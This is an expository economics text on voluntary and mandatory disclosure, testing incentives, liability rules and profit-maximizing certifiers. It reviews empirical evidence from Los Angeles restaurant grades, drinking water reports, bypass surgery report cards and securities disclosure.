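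Now suppose firms must disclose any result they have, and the state can enforce this. Buyers then know that a silent firm has not tested, so they pay it 1/2. A firm that tests gets 1 or 0 and can't hide the 0, so it earns 1/2 on average, the same as a silent firm, but has also paid k to test. No firm tests, and buyers learn less than they did when disclosure was voluntary.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, called it paradoxical that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their model. In the example, too, a free test would give a firm under the mandate no advantage, since its average price would be 1/2 whether or not it tested.

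A similar calculation applies when quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, shows that under voluntary disclosure all firms test if a test costs less than 12.5 on this scale, and none test if it costs more than 50. Between those costs, the market can settle with either all firms testing or none, because a firm gains more from a test when its rivals have tested and buyers distrust firms that disclose nothing.

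### When the lost tests matter

The tests discussed so far only redistribute money. Golding points out that such testing has no social benefit unless buyers dislike risk, so a mandate that stops it saves the testing cost k per firm. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Less testing can therefore be a reason to favor a mandate.

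Suppose that a test costs 0.1, half of products are good, and a buyer who knows a product is good can put it to a better use worth an extra 0.3. The test is then worth 0.15 on average, more than it costs, so firms ought to run it. A disclosure mandate does not stop them if sellers can charge for all of the extra value. A tested product sells for 0.65 on average, which leaves 0.55 after the cost of the test, while an untested product sells for 0.5.

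But if the seller can charge for only half of the extra value, because of competition or because it doesn't know customers' tastes, the average price of a tested product is 0.575. After paying for the test, the seller keeps 0.475, so under a mandate it does not test. Under voluntary disclosure it does test, because buyers would otherwise suspect it of hiding a bad result, and society gains 0.05 per product. If the better use were worth only 0.1, the test would be worth 0.05, which is less than it costs, so it would be better to discourage testing, as the mandate does.

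Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be the better rule. Under a mandate, buyers learn about firms' bad test results, and they don't undervalue the products of firms that are silent because they have no results to disclose. Under voluntary disclosure, firms test more, so more good news reaches buyers. The extra testing can be an improvement because firms usually capture less than the full value of information. When demand is linear, for example, a firm under a mandate gains exactly half of what its test is worth to society. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that a legislator could use to decide which rule is better.

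Their firms start out equally ignorant, but a real seller often suspects a problem. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, describe a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects that water beneath it threatens the foundations. A surveyor could settle the matter, and if there is water, someone could deal with it before it does more damage. But if the owner must disclose what the surveyor finds, he avoids hiring one so that buyers will take him for an owner with no particular worry. Owners of sound houses then hire surveyors they do not need, so that buyers will not take them for worried owners. The mandate thus discourages surveys where they would be most useful.

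Voluntary disclosure may do no better here, because an owner who finds water will not tell the buyer. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, the mandate is still the better rule. Voluntary disclosure can be better if the cost of investigating varies, if buyers make repairs on suspicion alone, or if owners improve the house before selling. Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose, but only after the contract is signed. The incentive to investigate is then between those under the other two rules, and buyers still learn about the water.

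Voluntary disclosure is also hard to maintain in practice. Bar-Gill and Porat note that a buyer can ask whether the seller has investigated and found bad news. If the law requires a truthful answer, the question turns voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure.

In a model by Herresthal, an official decides whether a product stays on the market and has a higher safety standard than the person testing it. If their standards differ enough, both are better off when testing is hidden and the tester chooses what to disclose. If their standards are closer, hidden testing makes the tester better off and the official worse off.

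The case for voluntary disclosure assumes that buyers care about the test results. If a test measures safety for people outside the sale, buyers pay the same whether a firm proves its product safe or discloses nothing, so firms can't get a higher price by testing. A disclosure mandate then can't discourage testing done to raise the price, because there is none, but it may still discourage tests that a firm would have run for its own purposes.

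### Duties to test and liability for harm

If the law made every firm in the example test and publish the result, no firm could profit by not testing, and all would earn 1/2 − k, as they do under voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure should be mandatory if the government can regulate testing perfectly. An AI law that required developers to publish known risks would likewise leave them a reason not to look for risks, unless it also specified what they must test.

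Regulators find it hard to decide which tests to require, because they do not know what each test would cost or reveal. Polinsky and Shavell give examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and need not test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not find out whether the smoke is toxic.

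Mandatory testing can also raise quality. In a rescaled version of one of Golding's examples, quality normally ranges from 0 to 100, but a better production process that costs about 1.6 more per unit raises the minimum to 50. This raises average quality from 50 to 75. Firms still may not adopt the process, because buyers cannot see the improvement and a test costs about 20. If the law requires everyone to test, firms can prove their products are good often enough to make the better process profitable. Society gains about 3 per unit after all costs, but it would lose about 1.6 if a test cost 25. Society would do best if firms improved their products without any tests, but then buyers would have no reason to pay for the improvement.

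Under *strict liability*, a firm must pay for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Suppose a product of quality 0 causes damage of 1, for which the firm must compensate the buyer. Buyers will then pay 1 for any product without needing to know its quality, because the firm compensates them if it is bad. Voluntary and mandatory disclosure therefore have the same result. The firm expects to pay 1/2 in compensation per product and will test if it can use the result. If it could repair a bad product for 0.4, for example, a test would save it 0.6 half the time, or 0.3 on average, which is more than k.

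| Rule | Firm's average earnings if it does not test | If it tests | Do firms test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 0, once others test | 1/2 − k | yes |
| Duty to disclose known results | 1/2 | 1/2 − k | no |
| Duty to test and disclose | not permitted | 1/2 − k | yes |
| Strict liability, no repair possible | 1/2 | 1/2 − k | no |
| Strict liability, repair costs 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.8 − k | yes |

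Many legal claims instead depend on *negligence*, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take just enough care to avoid paying, so buyers bear the remaining harm and the choice between voluntary and mandatory disclosure matters again. Under strict liability, buyers who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful. If the law denies compensation to careless buyers, firms have a reason to disclose even bad results, so that buyers take the right precautions.

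Polinsky and Shavell consider only harm to buyers, but strict liability could also apply to the polluting factory. If the factory had to pay its neighbors 20 for each unit, it would install the filter for 5 even if its customers did not care. This assumes that the victims can prove who harmed them and that the factory has the money to pay.

Penalties for concealing what a firm knew are riskier, because a firm can avoid them by staying ignorant. Golding warned that a liability rule could discourage testing. Dye (2017) found in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* that sellers may disclose less often when damages rise or withholding becomes easier to detect. This may be because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's asset, which makes silence more attractive.

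### Labels that hurt good sellers

A mandate can cover a feature that is only loosely related to quality, such as where a product was made. *When Market Unravelling Fails and Mandatory Disclosure Backfires* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2021) studies such labels in a market where buyers can also pay to learn a product's true quality. If sellers do not label voluntarily, requiring them to do so reduces what high-quality sellers earn. Buyers and low-quality sellers gain from the requirement if the label is informative enough.

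Mandatory disclosure can hurt the best sellers, although people usually expect it to reward them. One possible reason is that buyers trust the label and stop investigating. A mediocre wine from a famous region then sells as well as an excellent one from the same region, and the maker of the excellent wine would prefer that customers taste both. The results are worse when sellers can choose the labeled feature as well as their quality. The mandate then fails to raise average quality or make buyers better off, and sellers incur wasteful costs.

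Buyers may also take a mandatory label as a warning. Cision's *Sometimes product safety labels send the wrong message* reports on a model in which consumers often conclude from mandatory labels that genetically modified food is unsafe, and avoid it. This inference is reasonable if governments usually require labels for dangerous products, but it can mislead consumers when a government requires a label only for transparency.

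### Disclosures that few people read

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a broader case against mandates in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). A mandate helps consumers only if they notice the disclosure, read it, understand it and make a better choice as a result, and most people do not complete all these steps. A form that covers everything relevant is too long to absorb, and shorter forms accumulate because each new law adds another. Legislators continue to pass such laws partly because they look cheap and provoke little opposition. Overlawyered's *Five train wrecks of information disclosure law* (2013) drew on the article for a talk about product labels, citing examples such as California's Proposition 65 warnings and the leaflets packed with medicines.

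A disclosure mandate can succeed even if few people read the notice. Craswell (2006), in *Taking Information Seriously*, insists that the choice of any disclosure rule must consider both benefits and costs. *Disclosure as Distribution*, responding to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, similarly argues that anyone who judges mandates by their effect on welfare has to estimate both and compare them. For example, a notice that cost one cent to print and saved one reader in a thousand $50 would be worth five times its cost. A notice that everyone reads may still not be worth its cost if it leads nobody to a better decision.

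Disclosure can also help when ordinary buyers do not read it themselves. Dranove and Jin point out that certifiers may be better than buyers at judging a product, and that some, such as *U.S. News & World Report* with its college rankings, can work from public information without the sellers' cooperation. Few small shareholders study the accounts that American law has required of public companies since 1934, but professional analysts do, and their trades and advice affect the price everyone pays. In Fishman and Hagerty's model, a mandate benefits the customers who understand the disclosure even when it does not benefit the others.

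This reply is stronger for company accounts than for a medicine leaflet, which a patient may open at home without an expert. It also implies a different kind of disclosure, because analysts need detailed figures that would overwhelm a shopper and learn almost nothing from a one-line warning written for shoppers. The expert must also be honest, which is not certain, since Dranove and Jin note that some certifiers have financial ties to the sellers they rate.

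## What disclosure mandates have done

A disclosure mandate can change behavior in three ways. People may choose differently once they have the information, firms may improve whatever the mandate measures, and firms may make their figures look better without improving anything. Published scores could rise for either of the last two reasons, so researchers need other evidence to tell improvement from gaming. They also need a comparison group, because quality might have changed without the mandate, but few studies have both.

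### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had long scored restaurants out of 100. Now they also issued a card for the window, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied how the rule affected diners, restaurants and inspectors.

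Diners responded to the grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants graded A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose 0.7% at those graded B and fell 1% at those graded C. The comparison group was restaurants still waiting for their first graded inspection. These were probably similar to the rest, since inspectors visited at random times.

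The improvement in kitchen cleanliness is harder to measure. The average score rose from about 75 to 90 between 1996 and 1998, but two changes in the scoring method account for about 10 of those points. Jin and Leslie attribute another 4.4 points, or about 5%, to the compulsory cards. Every restaurant inspected after the start date received a card, so this estimate comes mainly from comparing scores before and after that date.

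Some of the 4.4 points may be due to lenient inspectors. Before the cards, the distribution of scores was smooth, but afterwards it had a sharp spike at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Restaurants might have cleaned just enough to reach 90, but Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation to spare a restaurant a B.

Each city in the county could decide whether to make display compulsory. In cities that had not yet done so, restaurants could choose whether to display their cards, and scores rose by 3.9%, almost as much as under the mandate. The rise may reflect unraveling, or restaurants may have been preparing for a mandate they expected soon. Revenues also suggest that unraveling was incomplete, because B and C restaurants did about as well as A restaurants where display was voluntary. Diners may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was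 still waiting for its inspection. If so, restaurants could hide bad grades, as in Dye's model, where buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has bad news or no information.

### The disputed fall in illness

More generous grading by inspectors would not have reduced illness, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that usually come from food. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and these illnesses with other digestive disorders. They estimated that the cards reduced admissions for food-related illnesses by 20%.

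This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. When they extended the data beyond the original five years, however, they found another explanation.

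Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which health officials traced mainly to contaminated eggs from a single ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994, and cases were still falling when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards. Cases declined similarly in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Orange County |
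|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards introduced in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The outbreak did not reach Northern California, so a comparison with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the cards. Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, yet the model produced the same "effect" there.

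They also found that the model wrongly assumed that foodborne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Admissions for foodborne illnesses fell there, while admissions for other digestive disorders rose. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison group, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the result removes the evidence for a large health benefit but does not rule out a modest one.

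Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintained that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that adding just two earlier years of data removed the effect. They also found a regional benefit implausible, because it would have had to reach ten counties at once and at full strength, while inspectors needed months to visit the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles alone. Their argument is stronger, since an egg-borne epidemic explains a region-wide decline that began four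 years before the cards.

The reanalysis did not examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, which still stand. Evidence from other cities is also stronger on diners' choices than on health. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get a second one. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. But lenient inspectors would also raise the number of A grades. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws, cites research by Ho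 that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among New York's inspectors.

### Drinking water

Households usually can't switch tap water suppliers the way diners can avoid a restaurant with a C grade. A 1996 amendment to the Safe Drinking Water Act required American water systems to give customers an annual report listing any violations of federal standards. The first reports covered 1998. Systems with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request, while larger ones had to publish it, for example in a newspaper. Systems with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online.

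*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger systems that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to more than 46,000 water systems nationwide. They matched systems subject to each requirement with similar systems that were not, and compared how their violations changed after the law. Disclosure reduced health-related violations by about a third, and the reduction lasted at least the four years in the data. Publishing a report seemed to matter more than how it reached customers, since the evidence that mailing it or posting it online had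 any extra effect was weak.

Customers' buying decisions can hardly explain this. Almost every system is a local monopoly, and half are publicly owned. Baker and colleagues estimate that even if every household drank only bottled water, the systems would lose about 3% of household use. The response also did not vary with customers' income, race or party, which is evidence against political pressure, a more natural explanation. Baker and colleagues think the systems most likely learned something from measuring and reporting their own performance, and then changed how they worked. They had no data on what the systems did, so this explanation rests mostly on the weakness of the others.

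Gaming could also explain some of the fall. Disinfectants create byproducts in water that may cause cancer, so a system could avoid alarming reports of bacteria by using more disinfectant and raising a less noticeable risk. Baker and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found none. They could not check whether systems chose their samples to miss violations, a practice Bennear and others had observed in earlier work. Checking that in Massachusetts alone had taken a year of searching through paper files.

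The violation records are also incomplete. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly passed on 76% of health-related violations to the national database, but only about 16% of failures to monitor or report. If the gaps are random, they only make an effect harder to detect, but a system that missed its tests might appear to have a clean record. The estimated reduction of a third is in recorded violations, and the study has no separate measure of illness to compare it with.

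### Bypass surgery

Hospitals, unlike restaurants and water systems, can improve their figures by choosing their patients. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but they could adjust only for what was in the records.

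A surgeon who examines a patient knows more than the records show. Suppose 1,000 patients have heart disease, half mild and half severe, and the records do not distinguish the two. Surgery cuts the risk of death from 4% to 2% for a mild case and from 20% to 10% for a severe one. There is room for 500 operations.

| | Operations on mild cases | Operations on severe cases | Published death rate | Deaths among all 1,000 patients |
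|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before report cards | 250 | 250 | 6% | 90 |
| After report cards | 400 | 100 | 3.6% | 102 |

The published death rate falls by 40%, but 12 more people die. Someone who studied only surgical patients would conclude that the report cards had saved lives.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this error by following everyone who might have needed the operation. They used Medicare records of elderly Americans admitted with a heart attack from 1987 to 1994. Because a heart attack is an emergency, most patients go straight to a hospital whether or not a surgeon would want to operate on them. The report cards were therefore unlikely to affect who was in the sample, even if they changed who had surgery. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

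Bypass surgery became more common in the two states, but it shifted from sicker to healthier patients. According to a summary by the University of Bristol, hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

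Doctors' accounts support this. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Better risk adjustment would not entirely remove the incentive to avoid very sick patients. Even if the adjustment were right on average, results for these patients vary more, and a surgeon with few cases might fear that a run of bad luck would ruin their reputation. A weak surgeon has another reason to prefer healthy patients, because if most of them survive no matter who operates, their results reveal little about the surgeon's skill.

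Other studies found that care in New York improved dramatically and that highly rated hospitals and doctors gained market share. Most looked only at patients who had the operation, so patient selection may have made the improvement look larger than it was. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog summary of later work, reports that both improvement and selection occur when report cards are public.

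### Company accounts and food labels

Investors can respond to disclosure much faster than patients can. The United States at first required only companies listed on stock exchanges to publish accounts, but amendments in 1964 extended the requirement to large companies whose shares traded elsewhere. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the newly covered companies with unaffected listed companies. Between the time the law was first proposed and the date it took effect, the most affected companies earned abnormal returns of 11.5% to 22.1%. Their shares rose about another 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply.

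Investors evidently expected to gain more from the mandate than it would cost the companies. They may have expected managers to run the companies better under scrutiny, or insiders to take less for themselves. If insiders took less, outside shareholders would benefit even though the company was no more productive. Share prices cannot distinguish between these two explanations, or show whether companies later learned to make their accounts look better than they should.

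The evidence on nutrition labels is narrower. The fattiest salad dressings in Mathios's study lost sales, so some shoppers chose differently. But the law was national, so there were no unlabeled American stores for comparison, and sales figures do not measure changes in recipes or improvements in health.

### When mandates have worked

| Mandate | Who produces the measure | Users' choices | Real improvement | Gaming |
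|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | county inspectors | more business for A restaurants | likely, but health benefit unproven | leniency near the cutoff |
| Water reports | water systems | little scope to switch | a third fewer recorded violations | possible selective sampling |
| Surgery report cards | states, from hospital records | better matching of patients to hospitals | disputed | selection of healthier patients |
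| Company accounts | companies, with outside auditors | higher share prices | possible | not measured |
| Nutrition labels | food makers | lower sales of the fattiest dressings | not measured | not measured |

A simple measure helps when people have to decide quickly. Diners responded to letter grades posted in restaurant windows, and in San Francisco they responded more to an alert than to a score alone. But simple grades need cutoffs, and scores can bunch at a cutoff, as the spike at 90 shows.

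Disclosure generally needs an audience that will act on it, and the size of the response varies widely. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which ratings led patients to choose better nursing homes, but only minimally. Baker and colleagues cite a more encouraging case: investor-owned electric utilities moved to cleaner fuels after they had to disclose their fuel mix. The change was larger among utilities that sold mainly to households, even though much of the harm from dirty fuel falls on other people. The water reports are a partial exception, because their most important readers may have been the managers who had to compile them.

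The most important condition is probably that firms do not control the measurement, which takes more than independent inspectors. New York calculated hospitals' death rates itself, but surgeons still decided which patients were counted. A water system can influence its results by choosing where and when to take samples. Even when the firm controls none of this, the inspector may sympathize with it, as in Los Angeles, or depend on it for income, as paid auditors do.

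### Rare and severe harms

All of these mandates concern things that happen often, such as meals, water tests, operations and share trades. It is much harder to find out whether disclosure prevents serious harm when that harm is rare. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness are already almost too rare for such a test. At California's 1999 rate, an average area in the Los Angeles study would have had only 1.3 a month. When Ho and colleagues planned a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and surrounding King County, they found that hospital admissions were too erratic for a good chance of detecting even a 20% effect. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain in an earlier version of their reanalysis that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of admissions.

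For a rarer harm, suppose that each of ten firms has a 1% chance of a disaster every year, and that a disclosure law would halve that chance. The chance that none of them has a disaster in ten years is about 37% without the law and 61% with it. A decade without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the law worked, and a single disaster would be only weak evidence that it had failed. Buyers and regulators would have the same difficulty in judging whether a firm that had avoided disaster was safe or just lucky.

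A mandate aimed at rare disasters therefore has to rely on substitutes that can be observed more often, such as test results, near misses or compliance with safety procedures. Water violations are one such substitute, since most do not cause a known outbreak. Firms can improve a substitute without reducing the danger, and there may be no measure of harm, like hospital admissions, to reveal the difference. Researchers took nearly 15 years to re-examine the claim about Los Angeles restaurants, even though they had hundreds of admissions a year to study.

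The evidence that users respond to disclosure applies poorly to such harms, because people rarely see the consequences of a bad choice and often are not the ones who suffer them. The evidence on gaming applies better, since a firm can select favorable tests whether or not the harm is common. The learning that Baker and colleagues suspect in water systems might also apply. If the law requires a firm to look for faults and report them, the firm can fix what it finds before anything goes wrong.

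## Why a monopoly certifier may reveal only pass or fail

An outside certifier can measure quality instead of the firm, but a for-profit certifier also chooses how much of its findings to publish, and it may earn the most by publishing very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier maximizes its profit by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard. It can still capture a large share of the *surplus*, the total gain from trade. The certifier in Lizzeri's model measures quality perfectly and never lies, but it withholds information because of how it earns its money.

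### The certification game

The certifier first announces a fee and a *disclosure rule*, which specifies what it will publish for each quality it might find. It cannot change either one later, and the fee does not depend on what it finds. Each seller knows its own quality and decides whether to pay. The certifier then examines the products of the sellers who paid and publishes what its rule requires. Sellers cannot suppress their reports. Buyers see which sellers paid, read the reports and bid what they expect each product to be worth.

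Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that sellers have no other way to prove it. If the certifier publishes exact quality, its fee acts like the cost of proof in the earlier example, so sellers pay only if their quality is above twice the fee. At a fee of 10, the top 80% of sellers pay, and the certifier earns 8 per seller in the market. At a fee of 40, only the top 20% pay, and it again earns 8. The most profitable fee is 25, which the top half pay, earning the certifier 12.5 per seller in the market.

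The certifier can charge only as much as the certified seller with the least to gain will pay. At a fee of 25, a type-50 seller gets a price of 50 with a certificate and 25 without one, so it will not pay more than 25. A type-100 seller would pay up to 75, but the certifier cannot charge it more than anyone else.

Now suppose the certifier publishes only whether quality is at least 50. Products that pass sell for 75, their average quality, while uncertified products still sell for 25. The type-50 seller now gains 50 from a certificate, so the certifier can double its fee to 50 without losing a customer. It earns an average of 25 per seller, counting those that don't buy a certificate. The type-100 seller is worse off, since its product sells for 75 instead of 100, but it still does no worse by paying the fee than by going uncertified.

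Lowering the standard brings in more customers at the same fee. With a standard of 20, passing products have an average quality of 60 and the rest average 10, so the certificate is still worth 50, and 80% of sellers buy it.

| What the certifier publishes | Best fee | Sellers who pay | Revenue per seller in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 25 | above 50 | 12.5 |
| Whether quality is at least 50 | 50 | above 50 | 25 |
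| Whether quality is at least 20 | 50 | above 20 | 40 |
| Whether quality is at least 1 | 50 | above 1 | 49.5 |
| Only that the seller paid | 50 | all | 50 |

In the last row, the certifier has no standard. As Weksler describes Lizzeri's result, the certifier only announces which firms have hired it. If every seller pays, a certified product sells for 50. If buyers assume that a seller who doesn't hire the certifier has a product of quality 0, that seller gets nothing, so every seller is willing to pay 50, even one whose product has quality 0. The certifier can therefore charge 50 without examining the products, which leaves the sellers with nothing.

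No other rule can earn the certifier more. Buyers are right about quality on average, so they pay an average of 50 per product. No seller will accept less than 0 after paying the fee, because it could get at least 0 without being certified. The certifier can therefore collect at most 50 per seller. In general, the limit is the average quality minus the lowest quality.

In this example, the certifier earns less if it draws any distinction among its customers. Suppose it gave an A to products above 50 and a B to the rest. A product with a B would sell for 25, so the certifier could either charge 25 and keep every seller or charge 50 and keep only those with an A, and it would earn 25 either way.

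This can happen even when sellers have only a rough idea of their own quality, as in *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020). The least promising seller to take a test benefits because buyers group it with better sellers. A more accurate test tends to correct buyers' overestimate of that seller, so the seller gains less from taking it. In the equilibrium that is best for the certifier, a less informative test therefore attracts more sellers at any given fee.

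### The penalty for staying away

Buyers learn nothing from the empty certificate. Sellers pay for it because of what buyers would think if they didn't. Every product would sell for 50 even without a certifier, and the seller would keep the money instead of paying all of it to the certifier. Sellers would be better off if none of them paid, but any seller who refused alone would get nothing. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) derives the same result in a different model and describes such certification as parasitic.

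The certifier has no reason to lie for money, because it earns the same flat fee for a good report as for a bad one, and no seller would bribe it when it publishes the same thing about everyone. But the flat fee also makes its reports uninformative. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) compares the flat fee with one that depends on the certificate. In the example, the certifier could publish every quality exactly and charge 80 for a certificate showing 80, and 30 for one showing 30. If buyers again assumed the worst about uncertified products, every seller would be willing to pay, and the certifier would again earn 50 on average.

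After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers proposed flat, upfront fees for credit rating agencies, because an agency that earns more from a better rating has a reason to inflate it. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, a flat-fee rule makes the market less transparent without reducing the certifier's maximum profit. Their certifier is always honest, so the model includes this cost of flat fees but not the reduction in rating inflation that the reformers wanted.

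### Products that should not be sold

In the example so far, every product is worth selling. Suppose instead that values are spread evenly from −100 to 100. A product with a value of −40 harms its buyer by 40, while its seller neither gains nor loses by keeping it, so it should not be sold.

The certifier now earns nothing from a certificate that reveals nothing. If every seller bought one, certified products would be worth 0 on average and buyers would pay nothing for them. The certifier therefore has to reveal something, and it earns the most by publishing only whether a product's value is above 0. Products that pass are worth 50 on average and uncertified products sell for nothing, so the certifier can charge 50. Half of the sellers pay, so the certifier earns 25 per seller in the market.

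This is again the whole surplus, because half of the products are worth 50 on average and nobody should buy the others. If the certifier raised the standard to 20, it could charge 60, but only 40% of sellers would pay, and revenue would fall to 24. If it lowered the standard to −20, 60% of sellers would pay, but the harmful products among them would cut the price, and so the fee, to 40, and revenue would again be 24. If it reported quality exactly, its best fee would be 50, and it would earn only 12.5. Sellers of products worth between 0 and 50 would not buy a certificate, so those products would go unsold.

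Pollrich and Strausz quote Lizzeri's summary that the certifier reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior". If every product is worth selling, that amount is zero. If some are harmful, buyers need to know which ones to avoid, but not how good the others are.

The certifier is useful in this second market because it lets buyers avoid the harmful products. Without it, trade would produce no gain on average. But the certifier takes the whole gain as its fee, so buyers and sellers are no better off than they would be without it. Everyone who applies passes, because sellers of harmful products know they would fail and do not pay the fee. Without the test, harmful products could get certificates too, though a regulator who saw a 100% pass rate might think the test was worthless.

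### What buyers believe about absent sellers

When every seller pays for the empty certificate, buyers never meet a seller who has stayed away, so they have no experience of what such a seller's product is worth. The certifier's revenue depends on buyers assuming the worst. Pollrich and Strausz specify this belief as part of the equilibrium. Celik and Strausz point out that it need not be contrived, since it is correct if only the worst type stays away. A very low standard can also support the belief. With a standard of 1, the sellers who stay away have products worth about 0.5 on average, and the certifier gives up only 0.5 in revenue.

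Even so, the same fee and disclosure rule can lead to different outcomes. Suppose the fee is 50 and only sellers with quality above 90 buy the empty certificate. Their products sell for 95 and all others for 45. The difference equals the fee, so no seller gains by changing its decision, but the certifier earns 5 instead of 50. Buyers may also reasonably decide that an empty certificate means nothing. They then pay 50 for any product, certified or not, and no seller pays the fee.

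A little real information removes most of these outcomes. According to *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2022), Lizzeri's certifier can extract the full surplus with a nearly uninformative test. Suppose the certifier charges 49 and publishes the exact quality of one certified product in a hundred, chosen at random. Better sellers then gain slightly more from a certificate, so the sellers who pay must be those above some quality cutoff. But whatever cutoff buyers expect, a certificate is worth at least 49.5 to a seller at that cutoff, which is more than the fee. Sellers just below it would then pay too, so the only stable cutoff is 0, where every seller pays.

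The outcome in which no seller pays for certification is harder to rule out. Kartik and colleagues do so by assuming that if buyers expected no seller to get certified and one did, they would take it for the best type, which has the most to gain. They would then pay 100 for its product and 50 for any other, so the best seller would be willing to pay a fee of 49. The assumption is reasonable, but it requires buyers to infer a lot from a certificate that contains almost no information.

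Even this assumption does not protect the certifier in every market. Suppose nearly all products have a quality between 40 and 60, but one in a thousand is a worthless fake. A certifier that only screens out fakes can charge 50 if every honest seller pays, because buyers then know that any uncertified product is a fake. But if buyers expect nobody to pay, an uncertified product sells for about 50, and even the best seller could get no more than 60 with a certificate, so nobody would pay more than about 10 for one. At a fee of 50, the certifier might therefore earn almost 50 per seller or nothing, and to be safe it would have to charge about 10.

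This market also shows that a certifier's revenue may have little to do with the value of its information. Removing one fake in a thousand raises the average quality of the remaining products by about 0.05, yet sellers may pay 50 each for a certificate. Ali and colleagues similarly warn that a certifier's profits are not in themselves evidence that certification makes anyone else better off.

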